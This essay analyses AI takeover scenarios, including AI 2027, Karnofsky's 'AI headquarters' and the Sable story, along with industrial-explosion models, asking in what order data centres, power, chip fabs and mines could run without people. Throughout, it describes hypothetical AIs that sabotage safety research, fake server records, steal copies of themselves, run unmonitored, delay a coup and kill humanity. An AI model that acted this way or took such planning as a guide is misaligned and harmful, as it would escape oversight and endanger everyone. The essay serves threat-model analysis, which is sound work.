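# The order in which AI takeover scenarios and industrial-explosion models automate data centres, power, chip-making and mining

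## What AI systems depend on, and what running it without people means

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software, but it depends on data centres, power stations, chip factories, and the mines and refineries that supply them. People operate and repair this industry today. Two kinds of writing about the future suppose that machines will take over the work. AI takeover scenarios describe how AI systems might come to control the world against human wishes. Models of an *industrial explosion* describe accelerating growth in physical production once machines can build more of the machines that do the work. These models often state the speed of growth as a *doubling time*, the time a quantity, such as the number of robots or total output, takes to double.

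Takeover scenarios and industrial-explosion models both have to automate the physical systems in some order, with some time between one system and the next. The order matters because people keep leverage over AI for as long as it needs their work. The research group AI Impacts argues that an AI which killed everyone in a world like the present one would probably doom itself, since nobody would be left to run the grid or make new chips. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, uses the term *self-sufficient AI* for AI systems and infrastructure that could keep making copies of themselves if all humans died. The matching term for a single physical system is *infrastructure autonomy*, which means that machines operate, repair and replace the system with no human work.

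### From the data centre back to the mine

AI chips run in data centres, groups of buildings that hold computers in racks, supply them with electricity and remove their heat. According to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI, a standard Nvidia rack holds 72 chips in a cabinet a little over two metres tall. It draws more than 100 kilowatts, enough for about 100 American homes. Air cannot remove that much heat, so a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, which is cooled by outdoor chillers. Batteries and backup generators cover power cuts. A data centre needs constant electricity from the power system and new chips from the fabs as old ones fail.

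A data centre gets its electricity from the grid, from generators on the site, or from both. OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, for instance, starts on its own gas-fired plant and adds a grid connection later. A power system needs fuel and heavy equipment, such as gas turbines and transformers, which change voltage. Supplies of turbines and transformers tightened over the past year, according to *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA). The equipment also depends on mining, and the IEA lists copper and gallium among the materials that data centres use.

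Factories called *fabs* make computer chips. One company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains. A fab builds up circuits on wafers, which are thin discs of very pure silicon. For each layer of the chip, workers and machines polish the wafer, deposit material on it, coat it with a light-sensitive film, project a pattern, etch the pattern in and strip off the film. Besides wafers, a fab needs specialised gases, cleaning and etching chemicals, polishing slurries and a lot of equipment, according to the OECD's *Understanding the semiconductor value chain*. The most complex machine projects the pattern in extreme ultraviolet light. It can weigh 165 tons, and only the Dutch company ASML makes it.

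The processor made in the fab is only part of an AI chip. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that sits beside it, and TSMC then joins the two in a step called packaging. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) shows that the tightest bottleneck in this supply chain moved from packaging in late 2024 to memory in 2025. Robots that could staff one TSMC fab would therefore leave much of chip fabrication to people.

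Mining and refining supply the silicon. Electric furnaces turn quartz into silicon metal, as the US Geological Survey's *Silicon Statistics and Information* describes, and refiners purify a small part of that metal to the grade that chips require. Manufacturers then melt it, form it into ingots and cut those into wafers. The crucibles for this step require unusually pure quartz. Goodin (2026), in *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)*, counts two companies that produce it in the United States, both around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. They crush, wash and sort the rock before purifying it with chemicals and heat, and at least one ships its product overseas for more processing. Goodin finds no economic substitute for most uses, although factory-grown quartz crystal would work at a higher price. A shortage of natural quartz would therefore raise an AI economy's costs but probably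 wouldn't stop it from making wafers.

The four systems depend on each other in a circle. The furnaces that make silicon run on electricity, and mines, refineries and power stations all use equipment with chips in it. No system can replace all its own parts until the others can do the same. When a scenario has one of the four running without people before the rest, it can only mean that nobody works *in* that system, while its spare parts still come from places where people work.

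### Automated, unattended, self-maintaining

A system has infrastructure autonomy if it can repair and replace itself indefinitely. This is easy to confuse with being highly automated or being able to run unattended for a while, but neither is enough.

A plant can be highly automated and still stop without its staff. Cotra and Lee debate this point in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*. Timothy B. Lee, a technology journalist, expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job with specialised machines and hire a person for the rest, such as carrying parts to the robot, unloading the truck and repairing what breaks. A system's *run-down time* is how long it keeps working after human work or new supplies stop, which depends on how long its stocks and equipment last. For example, a backup generator keeps a data centre going until the diesel runs out. A long run-down time shows only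 that the system would take longer to fail.

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) reports a NASA summer study of a factory on the Moon. The planners wanted to automate the factory as much as possible because sending workers there is costly and dangerous. But they saw that an automated factory would still use up its local ore, fall into disrepair or become obsolete, and that construction crews would then have to fly out. They therefore proposed a 100-ton "seed" factory that could build copies of itself. They judged whether a design would work by its *closure*, meaning whether the system can provide all the materials, parts and assembly techniques that its own operation requires.

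Closure comes in degrees, and the last few per cent are the hardest. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2013) returns to the lunar factory and notes that nearly full closure is vastly easier than full closure, mainly because making electronics and chips takes such heavy and elaborate equipment. But if every new machine contains a few parts from Earth, doubling the number of machines doubles the number of parts needed, and within a few decades even tiny computer chips cost too much to launch. Likewise, an industry that cuts human work per unit of output to 1 per cent of its original level needs as many workers as it started with once its output has grown a hundredfold.

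Controlling an operation is different from running it without people. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect a stage of *AI-directed human labour*, in which people do physical work by following an AI's step-by-step instructions. At that stage, an AI might make every decision at a mine and still depend on the miners.

### Surviving and growing

A population of AI systems can also survive without growing, and survival and growth require different work. Cotra writes that to avoid powering down, the AIs would have to maintain, repair and eventually replace their infrastructure, with robots looking after the power supply and the buildings that hold the chips. To grow, they could at first make their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same hardware. Once they could make no further efficiency gains, they would have to mine quartz, make wafers, etch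 chips, and put up new buildings and power plants.

Of the four systems, the AIs would need only data-centre upkeep and electric power to survive for a year. To survive for several decades they would also need chip fabrication and mining, though far fewer fabs and mines than growth requires, because chips wear out. AI Impacts gives the working life of an AI chip as about five to seven years. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, and maintaining a stock of that size would take some three to four million new chips a year. The AIs could delay the need for replacements by switching off most of the chips and keeping them as spares, but this would reduce their population.

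### Why there is more than one natural order

If an AI had to take over systems in the order they would fail without people, power and maintenance would come first. AI Impacts argues that the grid needs people and replacement parts, that chips wear out some years later, and that the chip supply chain relies on a great deal of knowledge that engineers have never written down. Mining comes late because closing a quartz mine does no harm until the stocks of quartz, wafers and finished chips run out. Fuel extraction is an exception and belongs near the front, because a gas-fired power station stops soon after its gas supply does.

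Ease of automation can reverse this order. In Metzger and colleagues' lunar industry, the first generation of machines digs and processes local soil to make gases, crude alloys and solar cells. The industry assembles circuit boards in the third generation, builds machines for printing chips in the fourth and makes its own chips only in the fifth. They point out that the technology for mining, chemical processing and metallurgy mostly exists already. However, their sequence describes what the Moon can make for itself, and people on Earth steer or supervise the robots for most of it. On Earth, different steps may be the hard ones to automate. Lee guesses that machines already do most of the routine work inside fabs, and he lists mining among the jobs that still need someone on site. He says the remaining fab work is repair by people with very specific knowledge. That work may be harder or easier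 to automate than digging, depending on how well AI systems acquire such knowledge.

The order of automation could also follow profit. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate between Cotra and Lee, suggested that the incentive to automate a TSMC fab is strong but may be weaker for the many suppliers further up the chain, which would put fabs before mines. Lee was not sure about the fabs, because if workers are not what limits output, automation saves little beyond their wages. Collier answered that the United States has too few people with the right training, which would hold back any large expansion of chip production. Cotra added that AI companies already strain TSMC's capacity, and that she expects strong economic pressure to scale up fab production in the next few years. If a shortage of skilled people is what holds back new fabs, the profit motive would favour automating chip fabrication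 early.

*Lead time* is the time from the decision to build a plant or mine to its first output. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *Energy demand from AI*, says that a data centre can be operational in two to three years, while the broader energy system takes longer to plan and build. If work on everything started on the same day, data centres would be ready before the power to run them. A sensible planner would therefore start on the power first, so lead time can support opposite orders, depending on whether steps are ranked by when they start or when they finish. Lead time also matters much less if robots move into plants that people have already built.

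### Gaps, and the reasons for an order

A *gap* is the time from when one system starts running without people to when the next one does. In an invented timeline, data-centre upkeep runs without people from 2031, electric power from 2033, chip fabrication from 2036, and mining and refining from 2037. The gaps are two years, three years and one year.

Each gap may contain two waits. Suppose the first robots able to do every job in a fab appear in 2034. The three years between power and chip fabrication, from 2033 to 2036, then consist of a one-year *capability gap*, until machines can do the work, and a two-year *deployment gap*, until enough of them are in place to do it. If robots able to do all the work of a mine also appear in 2034, the last gap, from 2036 to 2037, is all deployment, because those robots already exist when fabs start running without people.

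Better AI directly shortens a capability gap, while a deployment gap depends more on how fast factories can make robots and whether owners want them. In Cotra's example, AI could run the power plants but people still do, and if those people died, the AI might struggle to build and deploy robots in time. She guesses that deployment within the AI industry will trail capability by at most a couple of years, but calls this an open research problem. She also expects general-purpose robots to take on mining, construction and maintenance together. If she is right, the capability gaps between the four systems nearly disappear, and any remaining order comes from differences in deployment.

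A published order is an *argued order* if its source gives a reason for it: a technical dependency, a difference in difficulty, a lead time or an incentive. An *asserted order* is given without a reason, as when a story puts robots in the power stations one spring and in the mines the next without explaining why the mines could not come first. Davidson and Hadshar give an argued order. They place the automation of cognitive work before that of physical work because, they write, cognitive tasks cover a narrower range, have far more data to learn from, and avoid the friction of the real world.

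A source's reason for its order may still be weak, or may apply only in the setting it describes. Metzger and colleagues leave chip-making on the Moon until late, partly because it is difficult, which is also true on Earth, and partly because the equipment is heavy to launch, which is irrelevant to a fab that already exists. A source may also argue for its order but give no reason for the length of time between steps. A fab's need for electricity is a good reason to secure the power supply first, but it doesn't determine whether the fab follows in three months or ten years.

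## AI 2027: converted factories first, mines and energy last

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that loses control of its AI systems. During 2027 these systems take over AI research, and by December they are superintelligent, meaning far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Factories, mines and power stations have hardly changed by then. Scott Alexander, a co-author, explains why in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Better software research can take AI past human level without new factories, so the team had to ask what superintelligences would do in an otherwise normal world. Physical automation therefore starts in 2028, with AIs that are excellent managers but have very few robots.

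The story splits in October 2027, when a committee of company leaders and officials votes on whether to keep using an AI that seems to be sabotaging safety research. They keep it in the race ending, but shut it down and build a more transparent one in the slowdown ending. Eli Lifland, another co-author, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, that the team tried to write the main developments it thought most likely, then filled in specifics it knew were individually improbable.

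### The race ending

In 2028 the United States and China both set up special economic zones, where the government waives regulations and an AI acts as central planner. OpenBrain's AI at this stage, Agent-5, has few robots, so people build the factories. High pay draws displaced workers to the zones, and Agent-5 instructs them in every detail through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. The factories make some weapons and consumer goods, but most of their capacity goes into building more capacity. By the end of the year they make a million robots a month.

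Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that this economy would double in about a year if it had to rely on its own output. Trade shortens that time while the zones are small, because the human economy can sell them materials and machines and has plenty of old equipment to strip for parts. Trade helps less once the zones need more than people can supply.

In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs arrange a peace treaty under which a joint successor, Consensus-1, replaces them both. It runs on hardware the two AIs design together and secretly serves their goals. By late 2029 the zones are overcrowded, and new ones open around the world. A few people still trade with the robots, for instance by collecting disused machinery for scrap. By early 2030 the robot economy has filled the zones and large parts of the ocean, and for about three months it spreads factories and solar panels over prairies and icecaps.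 In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone, and its industry continues to operate.

Only this last event gives a date for infrastructure autonomy. After mid-2030 nobody is left to work, so whatever still runs does so without people. The build-up from the first zone to that point takes at most two and a half years.

### The slowdown ending

The slowdown ending describes the start of the build-up in more detail. In February 2028 OpenBrain, by then worth $10 trillion, begins buying car factories and converting them to make robots. The United States builds about a million cars a month, so a tenth of its car factories might make 100,000 robots a month. In the story, production is projected to reach a million a month by mid-year, counting humanoid robots, autonomous vehicles and specialised assembly-line equipment.

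At one robot per car, a million a month would take as much capacity as the whole US car industry. AI 2027 doesn't specify where the extra output comes from. It could come from more conversions, from new plants in the zones, or from humanoid robots being much lighter than cars. Growing tenfold in about four months means doubling roughly every five weeks, far faster than the race ending's doubling time of about a year. Converting an existing factory takes much less work than building a new one and everything that supplies it.

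Production in the slowdown ending is due to reach a million a month about six months earlier than in the race ending, even though the race ending has the more advanced AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues do not explain the difference, which suggests that they did not intend the month to be exact.

By May 2028 the zones are running. The new robots match or exceed human dexterity for most movements, and large AIs in data centres can steer them over the internet. But there are too few robots to take everyone's job. The Pentagon gets priority, and most of the new robots are for factories and construction sites. In June, factories around the world are still recruiting shifts of human workers and telling them exactly what to do. The scenario doesn't specify when data centres, power stations, fabs or mines get their share of the robots.

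That share matters because the scenario leaves almost no capability gap between one system and the next. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, told Luisa Rodriguez on the *80,000 Hours* podcast in September 2025 that he expected superintelligences to learn to operate robots incredibly fast, and thought producing enough robots would be more of a bottleneck. On this view, an AI could do the work of a miner, an electrician or a fab technician as soon as it had the robots. The order of automation would then depend on where the robots go first.

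### When the robots need their own mines and power

An appendix on doubling times sets out the order behind both endings. Existing factories switch to mass-producing robots, which help to build better factories, which make more and better robots. This cycle continues until the robot economy in all the zones is as large as the human economy. Human mines supply it until then, after which it has to find its own raw materials and energy. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect that by then the AIs will have found new sites for mines, and the newer factories will have made huge quantities of mining equipment and solar panels. They also imagine robots that strip-mine the seabed and new chemical processes that get more out of ore.

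The argument for this order is that a small robot economy can buy what it needs from a large human one, so it has no urgent reason to mine for itself. This argument is about need, and it doesn't imply that a mine is harder to automate than a factory. In his interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo includes mining robots and ore-processing equipment in the first package of machines that a company with superintelligence would want to build. Robots might therefore be mining long before the robot economy depends on what they mine.

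The argument is also weaker for some supplies than for others, because an economy's total size is a poor guide to when a particular input runs short. A robot economy a tenth the size of the human one could still need more electrical transformers or memory chips than the world makes, and would then have to expand those industries early.

AI 2027 gives no date for when the robot economy matches the human one, but its growth rates allow a rough estimate. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that growth in their story accelerates by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or about 32 times. The human economy doubles about every 20 years, so an economy growing 32 times faster would double about every seven and a half months. The table shows when the robot economy would catch up from three possible starting sizes, if the human economy stays as it is.

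| Size of the robot economy at the end of 2028, as a share of the human economy | Catches up if it doubles every 12 months | Catches up if it doubles every 7.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | mid-2035 | early 2033 |
| 10% | spring 2032 | early 2031 |
| 25% | end of 2030 | spring 2030 |

An industry that makes as many robots as the United States makes cars is probably closer to 1 per cent of the world economy than to 25 per cent. Starting from 1 per cent, it would have to double about every two months to catch up with the rest of the economy by early 2030, when robots fill large parts of the ocean in the scenario. The zones could catch up sooner by buying human factories, and their products might be worth far more than cars. But AI 2027 leaves only a little over a year between mass production of robots and the need for separate mines and power. The scenario's growth rates imply a gap of two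 to seven years, unless the zones are already very large by the end of 2028.

### Wartime conversion, five times faster

The precedent for the first step, converting existing factories, is the Second World War, when the United States and other countries switched car factories to making planes and tanks and redirected raw materials and transport to match. In *AI 2027*, a million superintelligences direct the conversion, and it goes about five times faster. Kokotajlo and colleagues call that speed a reasonable guess but say they are very uncertain.

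Alexander's example in Astral Codex Ten is Willow Run, a bomber factory that the US government asked Ford to build. Three years after the request, it was producing a bomber an hour. Ford had almost unlimited money, government support, talented leaders, and experience of building and staffing factories. Alexander expects a superintelligence to have the same advantages. Investors would want a stake in it, and competition with China would win it government support. An AI company could also afford to buy factories, since OpenAI was already worth more in 2025 than all the US car companies except Tesla combined. But he is sceptical that superintelligence could do in one year what took three in the 1940s, although he admits that he is relying on vague heuristics while the other forecasters have done research.

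A fivefold speed-up would cut Willow Run's three years to about seven months. In the slowdown ending, production reaches a million robots a month even sooner, four or five months after the first factory purchases. The argument for such speed is that AI removes coordination delays, because it can show every worker which piece to install while talking to every supplier about every delivery. Kokotajlo and colleagues also cite Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's claim that Elon Musk built one of the world's largest data centres in about a tenth of the normal time. They heavily discount this claim, and write that they would otherwise have projected much faster growth.

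By coordinating work better, a superintelligence could save much of the three years if most of that time went on waiting for decisions and correcting mistakes. It could save much less of the time spent making machine tools, pouring concrete and moving heavy equipment. AI 2027 describes the bottleneck in early 2028 as physical.

The wartime comparison also covers only the first step, converting factories. It is good evidence of how fast a country can change what its factories make. But people worked in the converted factories, mined the metal for them and generated their electricity, so the comparison has little bearing on how soon a mine or a power station could run without staff.

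### The car factory that makes its own weight in cars

Kokotajlo and colleagues broadly endorse the research organisation Forethought's estimates of robot growth and add some reference points. One is that a modern car plant produces about its own weight in cars in less than a year. They suggest that a fully robotic economy under superintelligent management might therefore reproduce itself in less than a year, as long as raw materials last.

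AI 2027 uses the example of Tesla's Shanghai factory, which has 4.5 million square feet of floor and makes 750,000 cars a year. At about two tons each, the cars weigh 1.5 million tons. AI 2027 estimates the factory's weight from the Empire State Building, which weighs 365,000 tons and has 2.77 million square feet of floor, or 0.13 tons per square foot. At the same weight per square foot, the factory would weigh about 590,000 tons and would produce its own weight in cars in just under five months. The factory is probably lighter than this, because a skyscraper needs stronger supports, so the time would probably be shorter.

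However, a car factory mostly assembles parts made elsewhere. Its steel, aluminium, glass, tyres, batteries and chips come from suppliers, who buy from refineries and mines, and all of them use electricity. A robot economy that reproduces itself has to copy these plants too. If the suppliers' plants weigh one and a half times as much as the car factory, the time needed to reproduce rises from five months to a year, and if they weigh nine times as much, it rises to about four years. For this reason, the NASA study of a lunar factory judged designs by their closure, meaning how much of what they needed they could make themselves, and a car factory on its own has very little closure.

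Weight is also a poor measure of difficulty. Much of a factory's weight is concrete and structural steel, which are cheap, whereas a ton of chip-making equipment takes far more skill and time to produce. The calculation also uses the output of car factories, but a robot economy would have to make construction equipment and machine tools and assemble them into a working plant before its capacity doubled. In the race ending, it also spends part of its output on weapons and consumer goods. The calculation is good evidence that final assembly is quick, but a one-year doubling time for everything from the mine to the finished robot looks optimistic.

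### Grass, insects and algae

Some plant and insect populations double in weeks, and bacteria in hours, so much faster growth seems physically possible. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine that the robot economy might eventually resemble a new kind of algae that doubles twice a day and covers the oceans in two months. In his interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo uses grass and algae as an upper bound on how fast a robot economy could grow. He accepts that growth may get harder as the growing things get bigger, and expects the early robot economy to grow much more slowly.

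The algae arithmetic is correct. Starting from one cell a hundredth of a millimetre across, covering the oceans takes about 82 doublings, or 41 days. Real algae can double within hours but have never covered the oceans, because they run short of nutrients and other organisms eat them. A doubling time under ideal conditions is therefore little guide to how long growth can last. A shortage of materials is also the problem that the appendix postpones until the robot economy has caught up with the human one.

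Grass also gets its energy from sunlight and its materials from air, water and soil. A machine that grew in the same way would do its own mining, power generation and manufacturing in one place, so there would be no order of automation to work out. But the robots that leave a converted car factory in 2028 need motors, wiring and chips, which come from long supply chains. The biological comparison may set a limit for some later technology, but it doesn't support the dates between 2028 and 2030.

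### Who repairs the data centres, and who runs the fabs?

*AI 2027* never specifies who repairs the data centres. In November 2027 OpenBrain gives Agent-5 more autonomy over several kinds of work, including making power plants and data centres more efficient, and by mid-2028 Agent-5 has complete control of the company's computing power. Someone still has to do the physical upkeep, such as replacing failed chips and fixing leaking pipes. The story gives no date for robots taking over this work, or for the first power station or electricity grid to run without human workers.

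In the slowdown ending, fabs begin converting in August 2028 to make tamper-evident chips for the treaty between the United States and China. By October the new chips are a significant minority of the total, and the whole replacement is supposed to take several months. The story doesn't mention who works in the fabs during the conversion or when the fabs stop needing people.

The scenario's supplement on computing power, *Compute Forecast* (Dean 2025), makes this schedule look tight. Dean projects a world stock of computing power equal to 100 million Nvidia H100s, a leading AI chip of 2023 and 2024, by the end of 2027. Of that stock, 60 million would be produced in 2027, and at that rate replacing all of it would take 20 months. The treaty requires replacing only a large majority of the chips, and the two sides can start with the most important ones, but doing so within several months would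 still require much faster production. Dean expects limits on wafer production to slow the yearly growth in chip production after 2027, from 65 per cent to about 25 per cent.

If robot output doubles every year while chip output grows by a quarter, chips will also soon limit the growth in robots, especially since AIs in data centres do much of the robots' thinking. Superintelligences might find ways to build fabs faster or to use fewer chips per robot. AI 2027 describes the conversion of car factories in some detail but gives no comparable account for fabs, which are much harder to build.

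Dean doesn't fill these gaps, because his projections stop at the end of 2027, before the first converted factory opens. He covers how many chips the industry makes, who owns them and how much power they draw, but not who maintains them. He expects AI to use about 60 gigawatts worldwide by the end of 2027, including about 50 in the United States, or around 3.5 per cent of the country's generating capacity. At that level the AIs could draw power from the human grid for some time, which fits the idea that a separate energy supply can wait, but they would depend on the people who run the grid.

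Dean also assumes that chips remain usable for about four years, somewhat less than AI Impacts' estimate of five to seven. Chips made in 2026 would then wear out in 2030, and those made in 2027 would wear out in 2031. Together they make up 85 per cent of his projected stock. Chips from 2028 and 2029 would last until 2032 or 2033. If the killing in mid-2030 ended all human help, the AI would therefore need working robots in its data centres and power stations almost at once, but it could survive for a couple of years without a fab or most mining.

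### Why the AI waits until 2030

According to AI 2027, December 2027 was probably the last month in which people had a plausible chance of keeping control. Agent-5 could perhaps stage a coup then, but people might still manage to switch it off, and they have nuclear weapons and a lead in physical capabilities. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that Agent-5 cares more about reliability than speed, because in waiting a few years it would lose only a tiny fraction of the resources it could eventually reach in space, whereas it could lose everything in a failed attempt. Consensus-1 later keeps waiting because gathering more power can raise its chance of success. It acts in 2030 because people have become an obstacle to its expansion.

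In his AXRP interview, Lifland adds a reason missing from these, which is the AI's need for human workers. He says the AI wants to be extremely confident that it has a self-sufficient base, and that it probably builds power plants and fabs, as well as robot factories, in 2028 and 2029. Alexander had made a similar point in Astral Codex Ten, writing that a superintelligence with hostile goals would want to automate the economy quickly so that it could get rid of people and still keep the economy running.

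Lifland concedes on AXRP that the AI's position may be a bit strange, since it is sure people won't take back control but not yet sure its industry can manage without them. He also says that waiting carries the risk of a natural disaster, such as a solar flare or an asteroid. When the host, Daniel Filan, suggests that the time needed to build everything sets the schedule, Lifland agrees that this is the basic logic. But he doesn't feel strongly about the length of the wait, and he doesn't think the team gave the exact timing much thought.

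The mid-2030 date is weak evidence of how long the four systems take to automate, because a cautious AI would wait for some time after the last system could run without people. In the story, the last system could reach that point well before mid-2030.

### Later dates for AI, but not for the build-up

Forecasts for AI itself have changed since AI 2027 came out. Lifland told AXRP that Kokotajlo's median for AI that beats top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks was 2028 when the scenario was published, already a year later than in the story. By the time Rodriguez interviewed Kokotajlo, it was 2029. Lifland put Kokotajlo's median at 2030, with about a 20 per cent chance of such AI by the end of 2027, in the AXRP interview, which took place some time before it was released. Lifland's own median was 2035, and 2036 for superintelligence, though he thought recent progress might bring his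 dates forward a little.

Neither of them gave a new figure for how long it would take to get from superintelligence to an industry without people. In the story it takes at most two and a half years, and adding this to Lifland's median date for superintelligence gives around 2039. But the interval could change with the starting date. Lifland's median for the time from fully automated coding to superintelligence is two years, but he thinks it could take ten or more. If it did, ordinary companies could put robots into many mines, fabs and power stations before superintelligence arrived, which would leave less to build afterwards. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has since published *AI 2040*, a scenario with a slower build-up.

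## What the AI depends on in other takeover stories

In *AI 2027* the AI builds its own industry while people still run the world, then kills them. Other writers have the AI attack while it still needs human workers, or give it a technology that makes power stations, fabs and mines unnecessary. Most of them focus more on whether an AI could win than on who would repair its equipment afterwards, so readers often have to infer how it is supplied from a sentence or two.

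### A headquarters before the offensive

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, supposes that AI systems have roughly human abilities, can do anything a person could do remotely from a computer, and for some reason all want to overthrow humanity. In his scenario, they win because there are so many of them.

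His numbers come from a report by Cotra. Training the first such AI takes about 10³⁰ calculations, and running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ per second. The computing power used for training could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That many copies would equal about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population, and they could earn money to rent more hardware.

In Karnofsky's scenario, people do most of the early work. Companies use AIs throughout the economy because it is profitable, and the AIs mostly behave well while they wait for an opportunity. But most of their servers are in a few places that people could attack or switch off, so the AIs need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", property where they can safely run servers and factories, do research and build robots. Human allies could buy or rent it in their own names, or the AIs could use a company's data centre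 and fake the records of what its servers are doing. The AIs then use the headquarters to earn money, buy more computers and build more factories until they are strong enough to attack. Karnofsky assumes that human-level AI arrives around 2036 but does not say how long the later steps would take.

Karnofsky justifies this order by the AI's need for protection from shutdown. He mentions servers, factories and robots, but never electric power, chip fabrication or mining. Until the offensive, the headquarters can buy electricity, chips and minerals from the human economy.

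The power an AI headquarters needed would depend heavily on how many copies it housed. An Nvidia H100 performs about 10¹⁵ calculations per second, enough for ten copies, so 300 million copies would occupy 30 million H100s. Dean forecasts that at the end of 2027 AI will use 60 gigawatts to run the equivalent of 100 million H100s. At that ratio the copies would draw about 18 gigawatts, the output of eighteen large nuclear reactors. Nobody could hide a power supply of that size, even if the copies themselves fitted in a fairly small space, perhaps underground, as Karnofsky suggests. A million copies would need only 60 megawatts, which a gas plant on the site could provide. Karnofsky also suggests spreading the AIs over many headquarters, and expects them to find ways of running more copies on the same chips.

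Karnofsky's blog, Cold Takes, uses "defeat" to mean that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. Of these, only killing everyone would require power stations and fabs that run without people. An AI that enslaved people could make them run the infrastructure, so Karnofsky's conclusion could hold even if none of it could run without them.

Karnofsky agrees that the possibility of people unplugging the servers makes things harder for the AIs, but he thinks a large population of them would find somewhere safe. He adds that by the time the threat was clear, the AIs' headquarters might be dangerous enough that people would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. In *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, the author doubts that anyone would know how to manage hundreds of millions of new AI workers who appeared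 within about a year, or that they would be much use outside sectors suited to large numbers of knowledge workers. Karnofsky's examples of well-paid AI work are science, software and financial trading, and none of these involves running a power station. The critic still finds an AI takeover plausible, and thinks it doesn't depend on such large numbers.

In Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the AI also prepares before it attacks. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book's sixth chapter, outlines four phases. Researchers first build an AI that can help to improve itself. The AI then takes over the work of improving itself and becomes far more intelligent. Next, it prepares in secret, pretending to be friendly and escaping human control if it has to. Finally, it acts openly, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition.

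In Bostrom's outline, the AI could get hardware, money and infrastructure by hacking, and military force by inventing new technology. But an AI that hacked a power station would control the switches and still need mechanics for the turbines. The outline has no dates and doesn't cover the upkeep of data centres, the power supply, fabs or mines. If the AI kills people at the start of the open phase, it must already have replaced their labour during the secret phase, or have a technology that can replace it almost immediately.

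The computer scientist Ernest Davis disputed the link between intelligence and power in a review of Bostrom's book. Bostrom argues that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans enormous power over other animals. Davis replies that a much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. He suggests that a supercomputer might be to people what an elephant is to a mouse. If he is right, a superintelligence might still have to wait for ordinary construction work. Karnofsky's argument avoids part of this dispute because his AIs need only human-level ability, although they too need robots or people to build things.

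### Sable attacks while it still needs people

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put the attack first in the story that forms the middle part of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The story is about Sable, an AI made by a fictional company called Galvanic. Galvanic tests Sable for sixteen hours on 200,000 GPUs, the chips that run AI, according to a passage from the book quoted in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Sable later steals a copy of itself and gets access to 2,000 GPUs for a central instance that nobody monitors, according to SuperSummary's study guide to the book.

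At 72 chips and 100 kilowatts per rack, the stolen capacity would fill 28 racks and draw about 3 megawatts, a hundredth of what the test needed. An escaped AI could survive on very little hardware and power. But most copies of Sable run on computers that Galvanic's customers own and maintain.

The table adds up the durations in the study guide. The dates are approximate because the guide doesn't give the exact interval before the pandemic.

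| Time since the test | What happens | Who does the physical work |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 months | Sable gathers money and human helpers, promotes robotics research and has a few advanced robots placed in a barn | People |
| About 5 months | It turns to sabotaging rival AI projects, and soon afterwards causes a pandemic | People |
| About 1 year | A tenth of the world's population has died, and resistance to automation ends | People, with more machines |
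| About 2 years | Android factories begin replacing dead workers | People and androids |
| 3 years | Sable becomes superintelligent and starts on molecular machines | Androids and a shrinking number of people |

Sable attacks early because it can sabotage most rival AI projects, but not those in military laboratories that keep their computers off outside networks. It therefore looks for a way to weaken human control without losing the infrastructure it depends on. It chooses a disease that lets it decide whom to save, which SuperSummary interprets as a way to preserve the workers who maintain data centres. The pandemic also gives everyone else a reason to keep those data centres running, because people devote every GPU in the world to copies of a smaller Sable that design treatments for individual patients.

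If a tenth of the world's working-age population died, androids would have to replace about 500 million people. At the rate *AI 2027* gives for the end of 2028, a million robots a month, replacing them one for one would take more than 40 years. But Sable only has to replace people whose work keeps AI going. Cotra, in her debate with Lee, guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people. If the number were 30 million and a tenth of them died, a million robots a month could replace them in three months. Sable would have to know which workers mattered, including those at obscure suppliers, but it could save the most important ones. Gradual replacement would also give it time to learn what fab engineers know but have never written down.

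In the study guide, chip-making appears only when Sable introduces flaws into rivals' chips, and existing power stations appear only when Sable comes to see nuclear reactors as primitive. Mining doesn't appear. The androids take over jobs as people die, so they don't automate the four systems in any particular order.

In *Why did you pick this setup?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they chose the plot because it was plausible and easy to write, and that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book. They also sketch other beginnings, including one in which AI spreads gradually through the economy until one day coordinated AIs can do without people. In that version, industrial automation would come before the takeover. Sable's early attack illustrates the reasonable point that an AI with dangerous rivals might not wait until it was self-sufficient,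 but Yudkowsky and Soares give no argument for the three-year schedule.

### Machines that live on air and sunlight

Sable depends on ordinary industry for three years because it can't safely make itself smarter. Further training would change its goals, and it doesn't understand its own workings well enough to redesign itself. Once it understands them, it improves itself until it is superintelligent, then develops molecular factories a few nanometres across in about a week. Later versions of the factories copy themselves from carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, all found in air, and may double in number every hour.

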